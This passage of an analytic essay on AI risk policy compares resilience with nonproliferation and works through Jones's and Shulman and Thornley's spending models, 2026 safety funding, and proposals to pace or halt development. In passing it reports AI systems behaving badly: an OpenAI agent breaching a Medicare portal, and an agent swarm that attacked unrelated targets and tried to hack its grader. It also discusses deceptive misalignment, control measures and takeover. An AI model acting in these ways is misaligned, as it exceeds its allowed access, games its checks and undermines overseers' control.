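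Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is software that finds security flaws. Programmers have long had "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, finding flaws at a scale no human can match. Criminals could download fuzzers too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems and could test them first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites, and that government help might have reduced the damage.

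The comparison with AI is imperfect because a skilled person usually has to turn the flaw a fuzzer finds into an attack, and AI can now do that part too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The defenders had found the flaws first, but attackers could use the published fixes to find them too. Delivering fixes faster would solve much of this problem, and Kapoor and Narayanan want more work of this kind.

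The same reasoning applies to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can test the checks for gaps. These measures help whether the attacker learned from an AI or a textbook. But DNA screening is itself a kind of nonproliferation, since it limits who can get dangerous DNA, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to restrict physical materials or general-purpose AI, and restricting materials affects far fewer honest people.

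Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation creates new risks. If a society relies on keeping AI in a few hands, a leaked model or cheaper training method could leave it without a defence. When most products depend on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. And if only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough for some kinds of safety research.

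### What they would fund and require

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on AI risks, especially on how criminals actually use AI, because people know surprisingly little about it. They also want funding for early warning systems and more technical experts in government. In the sequel, they add AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in products from companies outside the technology industry.

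Narayanan and Kapoor would also require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose more about their systems, make it mandatory to report harmful incidents, and give whistleblowers and outside researchers legal protection. Regulators in each industry would set safety standards, following the example of self-driving cars. In that industry, the cautious company Waymo leads the market, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this approach has worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a particular product and regulators were slow.

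This would take much more than Hanson's dozen people keeping watch, including new laws and a lot of public money. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect it to be far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation, though they don't estimate the burden of either approach. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) also recommends resilience, but as part of a strategy for competing with other countries.

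Narayanan and Kapoor think most of their measures would help however AI develops. They prefer such measures partly because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to guide policy. But they warn that encouraging competition, releasing open models and dividing authority among several regulators could make a superintelligent system harder to control, even while making power less concentrated. They recommend pursuing these measures "cautiously" and being ready to change course, so they too need a way to tell when their forecast has failed.

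### Unknown dangers and loss of control

Thompson objects that past technologies are a poor guide because AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. He also takes seriously the idea that AI could start improving itself, and contrasts it with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into more powerful machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will start improving itself by 2028 at 60 percent.

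Kapoor and Narayanan reply mainly by criticizing the extraordinary measures others propose. They ask supporters of these measures to say where they would stop, for example, whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict researchers from moving between countries. They expect that without a stated limit, governments will demand more power as AI improves, and again when the next powerful digital technology arrives. They add that resilience helps wherever the harm comes from.

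This is a good answer to vague proposals, but a remedy's drawbacks don't show how large the danger is. Unknown dangers are also hard to build resilience against. A hospital can prepare for an attack that nobody has thought of only through general measures such as backups and trained response teams. Nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so resilience has to keep the harm from growing that large. It could partly do this, since secure infrastructure makes both a terrorist attack and a takeover harder.

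Other critics object that a technology with gradual effects isn't necessarily controllable. Factories took decades to adapt to electricity because of how they worked, and another technology could spread just as slowly and still be impossible to control once it was widespread. That is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue for control separately. They distinguish a system's capabilities from its power to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing and want to limit the power. Each system would get only the access it needs, people would monitor it and be able to reverse its actions, and automatic cut-offs would stop it when it crossed a safety threshold.

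Narayanan and Kapoor also expect misaligned systems to fail early. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will switch it off long before anyone trusts it with something important. A system that behaves well until it has power would not be caught this way, but they call such deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect the deception.

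"AI as Normal Technology" describes catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. It compares this uncertainty to that over the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements settled the question. But the astronomers were measuring one asteroid on a fixed path, whereas AI developers replace their systems every few months, so evidence that one system is safe may not apply to the next.

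Some recent events count against their view. They predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, and research mathematics now looks like one of them. They also expect AI systems to earn access step by step, which the OpenAI agent that breached a Medicare portal had not done. But the breach also supports their emphasis on access controls.

They see little reason for countries to compete by neglecting safety, because accidents with ordinary AI products, like accidents at nuclear power plants, mostly hurt the country that allows them. That reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its developers could do harm anywhere.

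### Governments' poor record

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to share information, and many hospitals, utilities and businesses to fix their own systems. They think procedure and veto points have crippled the US government's ability to do this. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

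Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can do much of it alone. Kapoor and Narayanan understand the appeal but would rather repair normal policymaking. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to resort to harsher and less effective measures.

The admission weakens their case, because it means they are comparing an ideal version of resilience with a realistic version of nonproliferation. A government that can't organise security for hospitals won't get the benefits they describe. It might also run a licensing system badly, but it would have to supervise only a handful of companies.

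### How far behind open models are

The case against nonproliferation relies heavily on the claim that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best closed models. That is roughly true in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match earlier scores by the leading closed ones. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months.

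Some government tests show a longer gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025. It put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

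For misuse, the gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more than the average gap across all abilities. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found no further narrowing. These tests measure past lags, so they can't show how soon an open model will match today's best closed model. They also count from a model's release, so they leave out the stronger models that companies have in-house, such as the OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

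If open models were five years behind, restrictions on a few leading companies could give defenders five years to prepare, and nonproliferation would look much better. The short gap shows that restricting only closed models has little lasting effect, but not that restricting open models as well would fail. The gap is short partly because companies choose to publish their models and governments let them. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Kapoor and Narayanan have to rely on their arguments about enforcement and freedom to oppose a wider ban. The enforcement argument is strong as long as Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, since an American ban wouldn't stop them.

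Most of what advocates of ordinary policy and resilience propose doesn't depend on how far open models lag behind the most advanced ones. Hospital security, DNA screening and incident reports would still be useful, though less urgent, if open models were five years behind. The advocates' doubts about misalignment don't depend on the gap either. But if those doubts are wrong, a short gap makes loss of control harder to prevent, because many more people would have to keep dangerous systems under control. UK AISI points out that once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor how they use it.

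A few months can still be valuable. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that limiting access may help in the short run. Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. The value of a few months depends on the defender. A software company can find and repair many flaws in that time, but a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff probably can't.

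## The case for very large research spending

People could pay to make harm from AI less likely instead of preparing for it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what share of national income people should give up to make it safer. He concludes that at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year is worth spending in most of the cases he considers, even if nobody cares about future generations. In the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson's (2026) article on Jones's work. Jones says in the article that he can't give the exact number, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

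### The simple calculation

Jones starts with the *value of a statistical life*, the sum policymakers use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the reduction would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that economists estimate such sums by asking people or by looking at their behavior, such as how much they pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

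Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). That is a one-time payment to protect a remaining life of perhaps 40 years. If the danger will reach its critical point within two decades, people can spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year, or more than 5 percent of GDP.

That amount is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk. They should pay at most half as much to remove half of it, and nothing if the spending would not reduce it.

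The 1 percent risk is an assumption, and a cautious one by the standards of the field. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The $10 million figure is harder to justify, because economists derive it from risks of around 1 in 10,000 and Jones applies it to a risk a hundred times larger. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one, and would miss the last thousand dollars much more than the first. Jones's full model accounts for this.

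### The model

A single typical person in the model stands for everyone. For the first *T* years, this person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of that time, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. The chance of extinction is *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Jones uses these values:

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
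|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | Years until the danger comes to a head | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| *δ*₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| *φ* | Share of that risk that unlimited money could remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| *ξ* | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| *v* | Value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |

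The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption. Jones reduces it to account for the years before the danger arrives, and discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

The best amount to spend satisfies

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*

The left side is the extra satisfaction the person gets from consuming one more dollar now. On the right, −*δ*′(*x*) is how much one more dollar of safety spending lowers the chance of extinction, *V* is the satisfaction the person expects from the rest of life, and *β* discounts that satisfaction because it comes in the future. As long as the right side is larger, the person gains by moving a dollar from consumption to safety. Each dollar moved raises the left side, because the person has less to consume, and lowers the right side, because additional safety spending does less, so the two sides eventually become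 equal.

Jones rearranges this into a form that is easier to use, where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks *η* is plausibly at least 0.01. With a 1 percent risk and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, that gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

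To get more exact results he needs a formula for the risk:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

The first term is the part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. Jones chooses *α* so that spending a year's GDP removes the share *ξ* of the removable risk. In the baseline, that spending would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, according to his slides from August 2025. Jones has no measurements to support his values for *φ* or *ξ*, and whether money can buy safety at all is a large open question, so he tries many values.

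### What the model recommends

Jones's main table changes one assumption at a time. The middle column gives the best share of GDP to spend each year until the danger reaches its critical point, and the last column gives the risk that remains.

| Case | Spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Half the risk (0.5%) | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Twice the risk (2%) | 23.2 | 1.20 |
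| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| Spending less effective (*ξ* = 20%) | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Spending more effective (*ξ* = 80%) | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count (as many as are alive today) | 29.5 | 0.56 |

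The best share to spend can fall when spending is more effective. At *ξ* = 80% it is lower than in the baseline, because less money is enough.

Jones also ran ten million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from its range. Justified spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. The average rose to 18.4 percent when he counted future people, and to 20.7 percent when he let the risk go as high as 10 percent.

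In a third of the original simulations, the best amount was zero. Jones derives a simple test for this. Spending is not worthwhile if

*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of the lives that the removable part of the risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending passes easily. It fails if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if each dollar does a fifth as much good. The cases against spending therefore combine a low risk with ineffective remedies, and there is little middle ground, since the best amount climbs steeply once it rises above zero.

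### A mistake in the units

The model's results don't agree with the simple calculation it is supposed to refine. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, which is worth $50,000 a person at $10 million a life. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. Someone who valued their life at $10 million would therefore refuse to pay for it.

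The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula for the risk counts all *T* years of spending, but the condition for the best amount weighs the benefit, measured in years of consumption, against the cost of a single year. If the cost also runs for *T* years, the *T* cancels and the test for zero spending becomes *ξ* × WTP < 1. In the baseline, the left side drops from 3 to 0.3 (0.4 without Jones's approximation), so the best amount is zero.

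The correction changes most of Jones's results. Of the twelve cases in the table, only the one that counts future people would still justify any spending, at about 5 percent of GDP a year. By a rough recalculation, only about one in seven simulations would justify any spending, compared with two in three before. Jones's August slides repeat the original figures, and the abstract of his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the conclusion that spending 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases even without counting future generations. With the correction, his own assumptions about risk and effectiveness don't support that conclusion.

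The case for large spending can still be made, because those assumptions are pessimistic about how much spending reduces the risk and put the risk itself lower than the survey does. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is worthwhile in the corrected model once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians, the optimal amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. It is also hard to believe that spending a full year of the country's output would remove only a quarter of the risk, unless most of the risk can't be reduced at all.

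A simpler test works without the model. There are about 330 million Americans, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,300 trillion. Spending $100 billion is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance that they all die by more than 1 in 33,000, or 0.003 percentage points. In his slides Jones calls spending of that size, a third of 1 percent of GDP, "straightforward to justify". In his baseline, the money lowers the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points, so a programme would have to work about three times as well as he assumes to pass this test. It may well do so, particularly at the start, when researchers can take up the most promising ideas first, but that is a judgement about research that can't be settled by the value of life.

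### The comparison with Covid

Jones's other argument is that Americans have already accepted a similar economic cost to reduce a deadly risk. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, and he puts its mortality rate at about 0.3 percent. To limit the deaths, people cut back on travel, work and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. He argues that if a 0.3 percent risk justified that loss, the risk from AI, which many experts think is at least as large, could justify comparable spending.

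He says that the comparison has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow suggests it was too low. Using an early estimate that Covid would kill 0.44 percent of people, they found that society would be willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

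The length of the pandemic matters more than Jones allows. Losing 4 percent of one year's GDP to deal with a 0.3 percent risk is equivalent to losing about 13 percent for each percentage point of risk. For a 1 percent risk, that is 1.3 percent a year if spread over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year over twenty. The Covid comparison therefore supports something close to Jones's minimum of 1 percent, but not the 5 percent in his simple calculation or the 15.8 percent in his baseline.

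Even that may overstate how much people were willing to pay to reduce the risk. The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions. The risk people were trying to avoid was larger, so they paid less per percentage point than the comparison implies. Some of the lost output was also involuntary, such as the work lost by waiters whose restaurants closed. On the other hand, the economic damage continued after the first year, and most of the people who died of Covid were old, whereas extinction would also kill children, who have most of their lives ahead of them.

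The biggest difference is that people who took precautions against Covid directly protected themselves. Someone who stayed at home in April 2020 was less likely to catch the virus that week, whatever the neighbours did, while someone who pays for AI safety research gets a tiny share of a benefit that goes to everyone and can't tell whether the research worked. Covid is good evidence that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of a fraction of a percent when they can see the danger and protect themselves, but weak evidence that they would give up as much for research into a danger that many of them doubt.

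Companies face the same problem, which Jones describes to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off. Each AI company reasons that it can't prevent a disaster by slowing down alone, and that it may be more careful than its rivals, so it keeps racing. This gives governments a reason to pay for safety or make companies pay. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research.

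### Cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Some of the best-known arguments for spending to reduce existential risk rely on *longtermism*, which gives great weight to the long-term future of humanity. If humanity survives, an enormous number of people may live after us, and an existential catastrophe would prevent all those lives. On this view, even a minuscule reduction in the risk could be worth almost any sacrifice.

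Shulman and Thornley have some sympathy with that view but think democratic governments can't act on it. Many people don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. The argument could also lead a government to adopt policies that would get it voted out, such as raising taxes, cutting pensions and medical care, building sealed underground colonies, and holding back useful technologies that carried only a very small risk.

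Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify doing much more than they do now to prevent global catastrophes. The US government already uses cost-benefit analysis for car safety and air pollution, and Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together.

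The risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade. Some people might survive a catastrophe, so the average American's risk of dying from one in the next ten years comes to about 1 percent, around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

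They then estimate what a ten-year package of precautions would cost and achieve:

- The package would cost less than $400 billion. It includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance.
- It would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so this would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
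- At $7 million a life, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Future benefits count for less than present ones. If the government pays everything at the start, gets the benefit only after ten years, and discounts at 7 percent a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion.

The package's benefits exceed its costs by a wide margin, even though each assumption about money makes that harder to achieve. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to people who are alive now, and that share alone would justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure and more ordinary values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

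Shulman and Thornley have no measurement for the 0.1 points either. They ask the reader to imagine a thousand versions of our world that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Their estimate is far more optimistic than Jones's. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by less than 0.005 points. Shulman and Thornley expect more than twenty times that reduction in risk from the same money, though most of it would go to dangers other than AI.

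Their argument is stronger for pandemics, because it doesn't have to rely on forecasts of something that has never happened. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion in total. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they think the precautions would cost. There is no comparable calculation for AI, because there has been no AI disaster whose cost could be measured.

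AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of Shulman and Thornley's package over the decade. At their most cautious values, that spending would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.0015 percentage points to be worthwhile, so they make a strong case for spending $1 billion a year on AI. Jones's 1 percent of GDP is more than three hundred times that. Both arguments use the value of a statistical life and conclude that governments spend too little, but Shulman and Thornley costed a list of existing proposals, whereas Jones looked for the point at which further spending would stop being worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley don't treat $10 billion as an upper limit, but they also don't show that the next $300 billion would be as well spent.

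Their method also gives countries a reason to share the cost. In one of their examples, a measure costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points. That is too much for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries, because they would all benefit. They would leave it to longtermists to persuade people to pay for things that mostly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

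### A third of research budgets

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Their proposal does not rely on an estimate of the risk.

Setting safety spending at a fixed share of a company's AI research spending doesn't require anyone to agree on the chance of extinction or the value of a life. It also ties safety spending to the research that creates the danger. If a company doubles its research spending, its safety spending doubles too, whereas a share of GDP would stay almost the same even if AI development stopped.

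The weakness of the one-third target is that it's hard to decide what spending counts toward it. "Ethical use" covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control, so a company could spend the full third without studying the most severe risks. Research that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, and a company under pressure to reach a third would have a strong incentive to count it. The figure reflects the view that safety deserves effort on the same scale as capabilities, not a calculation. Because much of the cost of AI research is computing, some people who want to slow development would set the share in computing power instead of money.

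### What people are spending in 2026

The largest funder with published figures is Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

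Not all of this is safety research. Epoch AI, for instance, is receiving $68 million over three years and will expand its work on data and benchmarks. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, is receiving more than $70 million over two years. The totals are commitments, and recipients will spend some of the money in later years.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is to Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026), the organisation started in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. The grant is worth up to $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The announcement does not give the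 period the grant covers. Almost all the money is for AI safety research in the strict sense. Resolution wants to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on preventing misalignment, or else to find out why the problem is hard. A small part will go to other researchers and to services that the field shares.

On October 14, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, promised British safety researchers computing worth $250 million and said that AI capabilities and AI safety had to improve together (trend.at, *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK*, 2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that the pledge covers five years, an average of $50 million a year, and that the researchers will get computer time but no cash. Universities will therefore still have to find the salaries of the people who use it. British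 cloud companies are to supply the computers, on terms that Nvidia has not yet settled. The research will cover the safety of AI agents, the security of open models, and defences against real threats, so most of it counts as safety research. Nvidia also plans to invest in five British start-ups, but these work on subjects such as drug design and quantum computing.

The British government's package sounds like the biggest of the three. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts it at around £600 million, and the listed items add up to £621 million. Sorted by purpose, they look like this:

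| Purpose | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
| Protection against biological threats | £165 million | 27% |
| Protection against cyberattacks | £130 million | 21% |
| Industry, skills, public services and economic research | £206 million | 33% |

Only the first line of the table is clearly AI safety research. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the institute will use the money to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards. The biological money includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will use AI to detect outbreaks early and to develop vaccines and treatments. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience, which would also be useful against a natural epidemic. OpenAI and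 Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million more, mostly as credit for using their models. The last line includes an academy for chip designers and a fund that invests in British AI companies, which will add to AI capabilities if they succeed.

Of about $1.2 billion in headline figures for Resolution, Nvidia and Britain, at most $570 million is for AI safety research, and $250 million of that is computing time over five years. The wider total for 2026 comes to an estimated $1.2 billion or a little more. This adds the British institute's £120 million (about $160 million) and one year of Nvidia's pledge to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, which already includes the Resolution grant. The estimate includes field-building and money for later years, but it omits other donors and governments and, above all, the safety teams inside AI companies, whose budgets could be larger than everything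 else together.

According to Reuters, Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, which is ten times the total. Not all of that was for research, but if it had been, the one-third rule would have required the company to spend about $4 billion on safety. Jones's 1 percent of American GDP is around 250 times the total, and even the $100 billion he calls easy to justify is about 80 times as much.

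However, Shulman and Thornley's package allowed up to $1 billion a year for AI safety and governance, and a single philanthropic organisation now commits that much. Anyone who cites them to argue that spending on AI safety is far too low needs to show that the next billion would also do enough good to justify spending it.

The field may not be able to absorb much more money at once. Coefficient Giving's funding has grown about sixfold in two years, and it says its growth is limited mainly by staff time, with more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution will pay well above what universities and most non-profits offer but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their researchers. Money can attract researchers from those companies and train new researchers, but not within a few months.

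A programme of $310 billion a year could therefore hardly consist of research alone, and Jones doesn't assume that it would. In his model, safety spending is any sacrifice of consumption that makes a catastrophe less likely, just as the cost of Covid was mostly lost business, not medical research. His slides suggest slowing AI development and concentrating on narrower systems, for instance in medicine, as two such sacrifices.

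## The case for slowing development as well

Some people who want far more safety research think it will fail unless AI development also slows down. Researchers have to find a system's flaws and test fixes before someone builds a more capable system. More money lets them run more experiments at once, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. If developers reach the next level of capability in three months instead of twelve, safety researchers have a quarter of the time, whatever their budget.

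Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted this view in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI systems have done much more of the work of building their successors, and he thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. Second, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face alarmed him. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

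Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people much, so studying their misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Hanson also wanted safety researchers to wait for real systems with real faults, and those now exist, but researchers may not have long to study each one.

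In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### Pacing, conditional halts and bans

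Amodei supports pacing, which means continuing development at a lower speed, but opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier.

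A conditional halt stops development until a condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would favor restarting development but going as slowly as possible without losing the race.

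On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a policy between pacing AI development and halting it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI companies would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass a limit, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, so development would stop only if safety work fell behind. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

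Their plan needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A model could then become much more capable without getting much better at predicting text.

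A ban prohibits development indefinitely. The best-known call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The proposal is strictly a conditional halt, but its conditions are demanding, since even a complete technical solution would not be enough if the public was still opposed. Work on less capable AI could continue.

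Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, thinks nobody will ever learn to control a superintelligence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. One car obeys literally and stops in the middle of the motorway. A second pulls over at the first safe place. A third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest area. A fourth doesn't wait for orders and drives to the gym, because it calculates that the passenger needs exercise. As the car relies more on its own judgement, it becomes less likely to follow a bad order disastrously, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy argues that no point on this scale gives people both safety and control once the machine is far more intelligent than they are. He adds that people can't fully predict such a machine, understand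 its reasons or prove that it has no faults.

If Yampolskiy is right, research on controlling superintelligence can't succeed however much money or time it gets, and the only safe choice is not to build one. But his arguments mostly show that people can't be certain of control, and people accept small risks from many other technologies. His argument is stronger over long periods, because a superintelligence would have to stay safe for as long as it existed. A 1 percent chance of disaster every year compounds to about 63 percent over a century.

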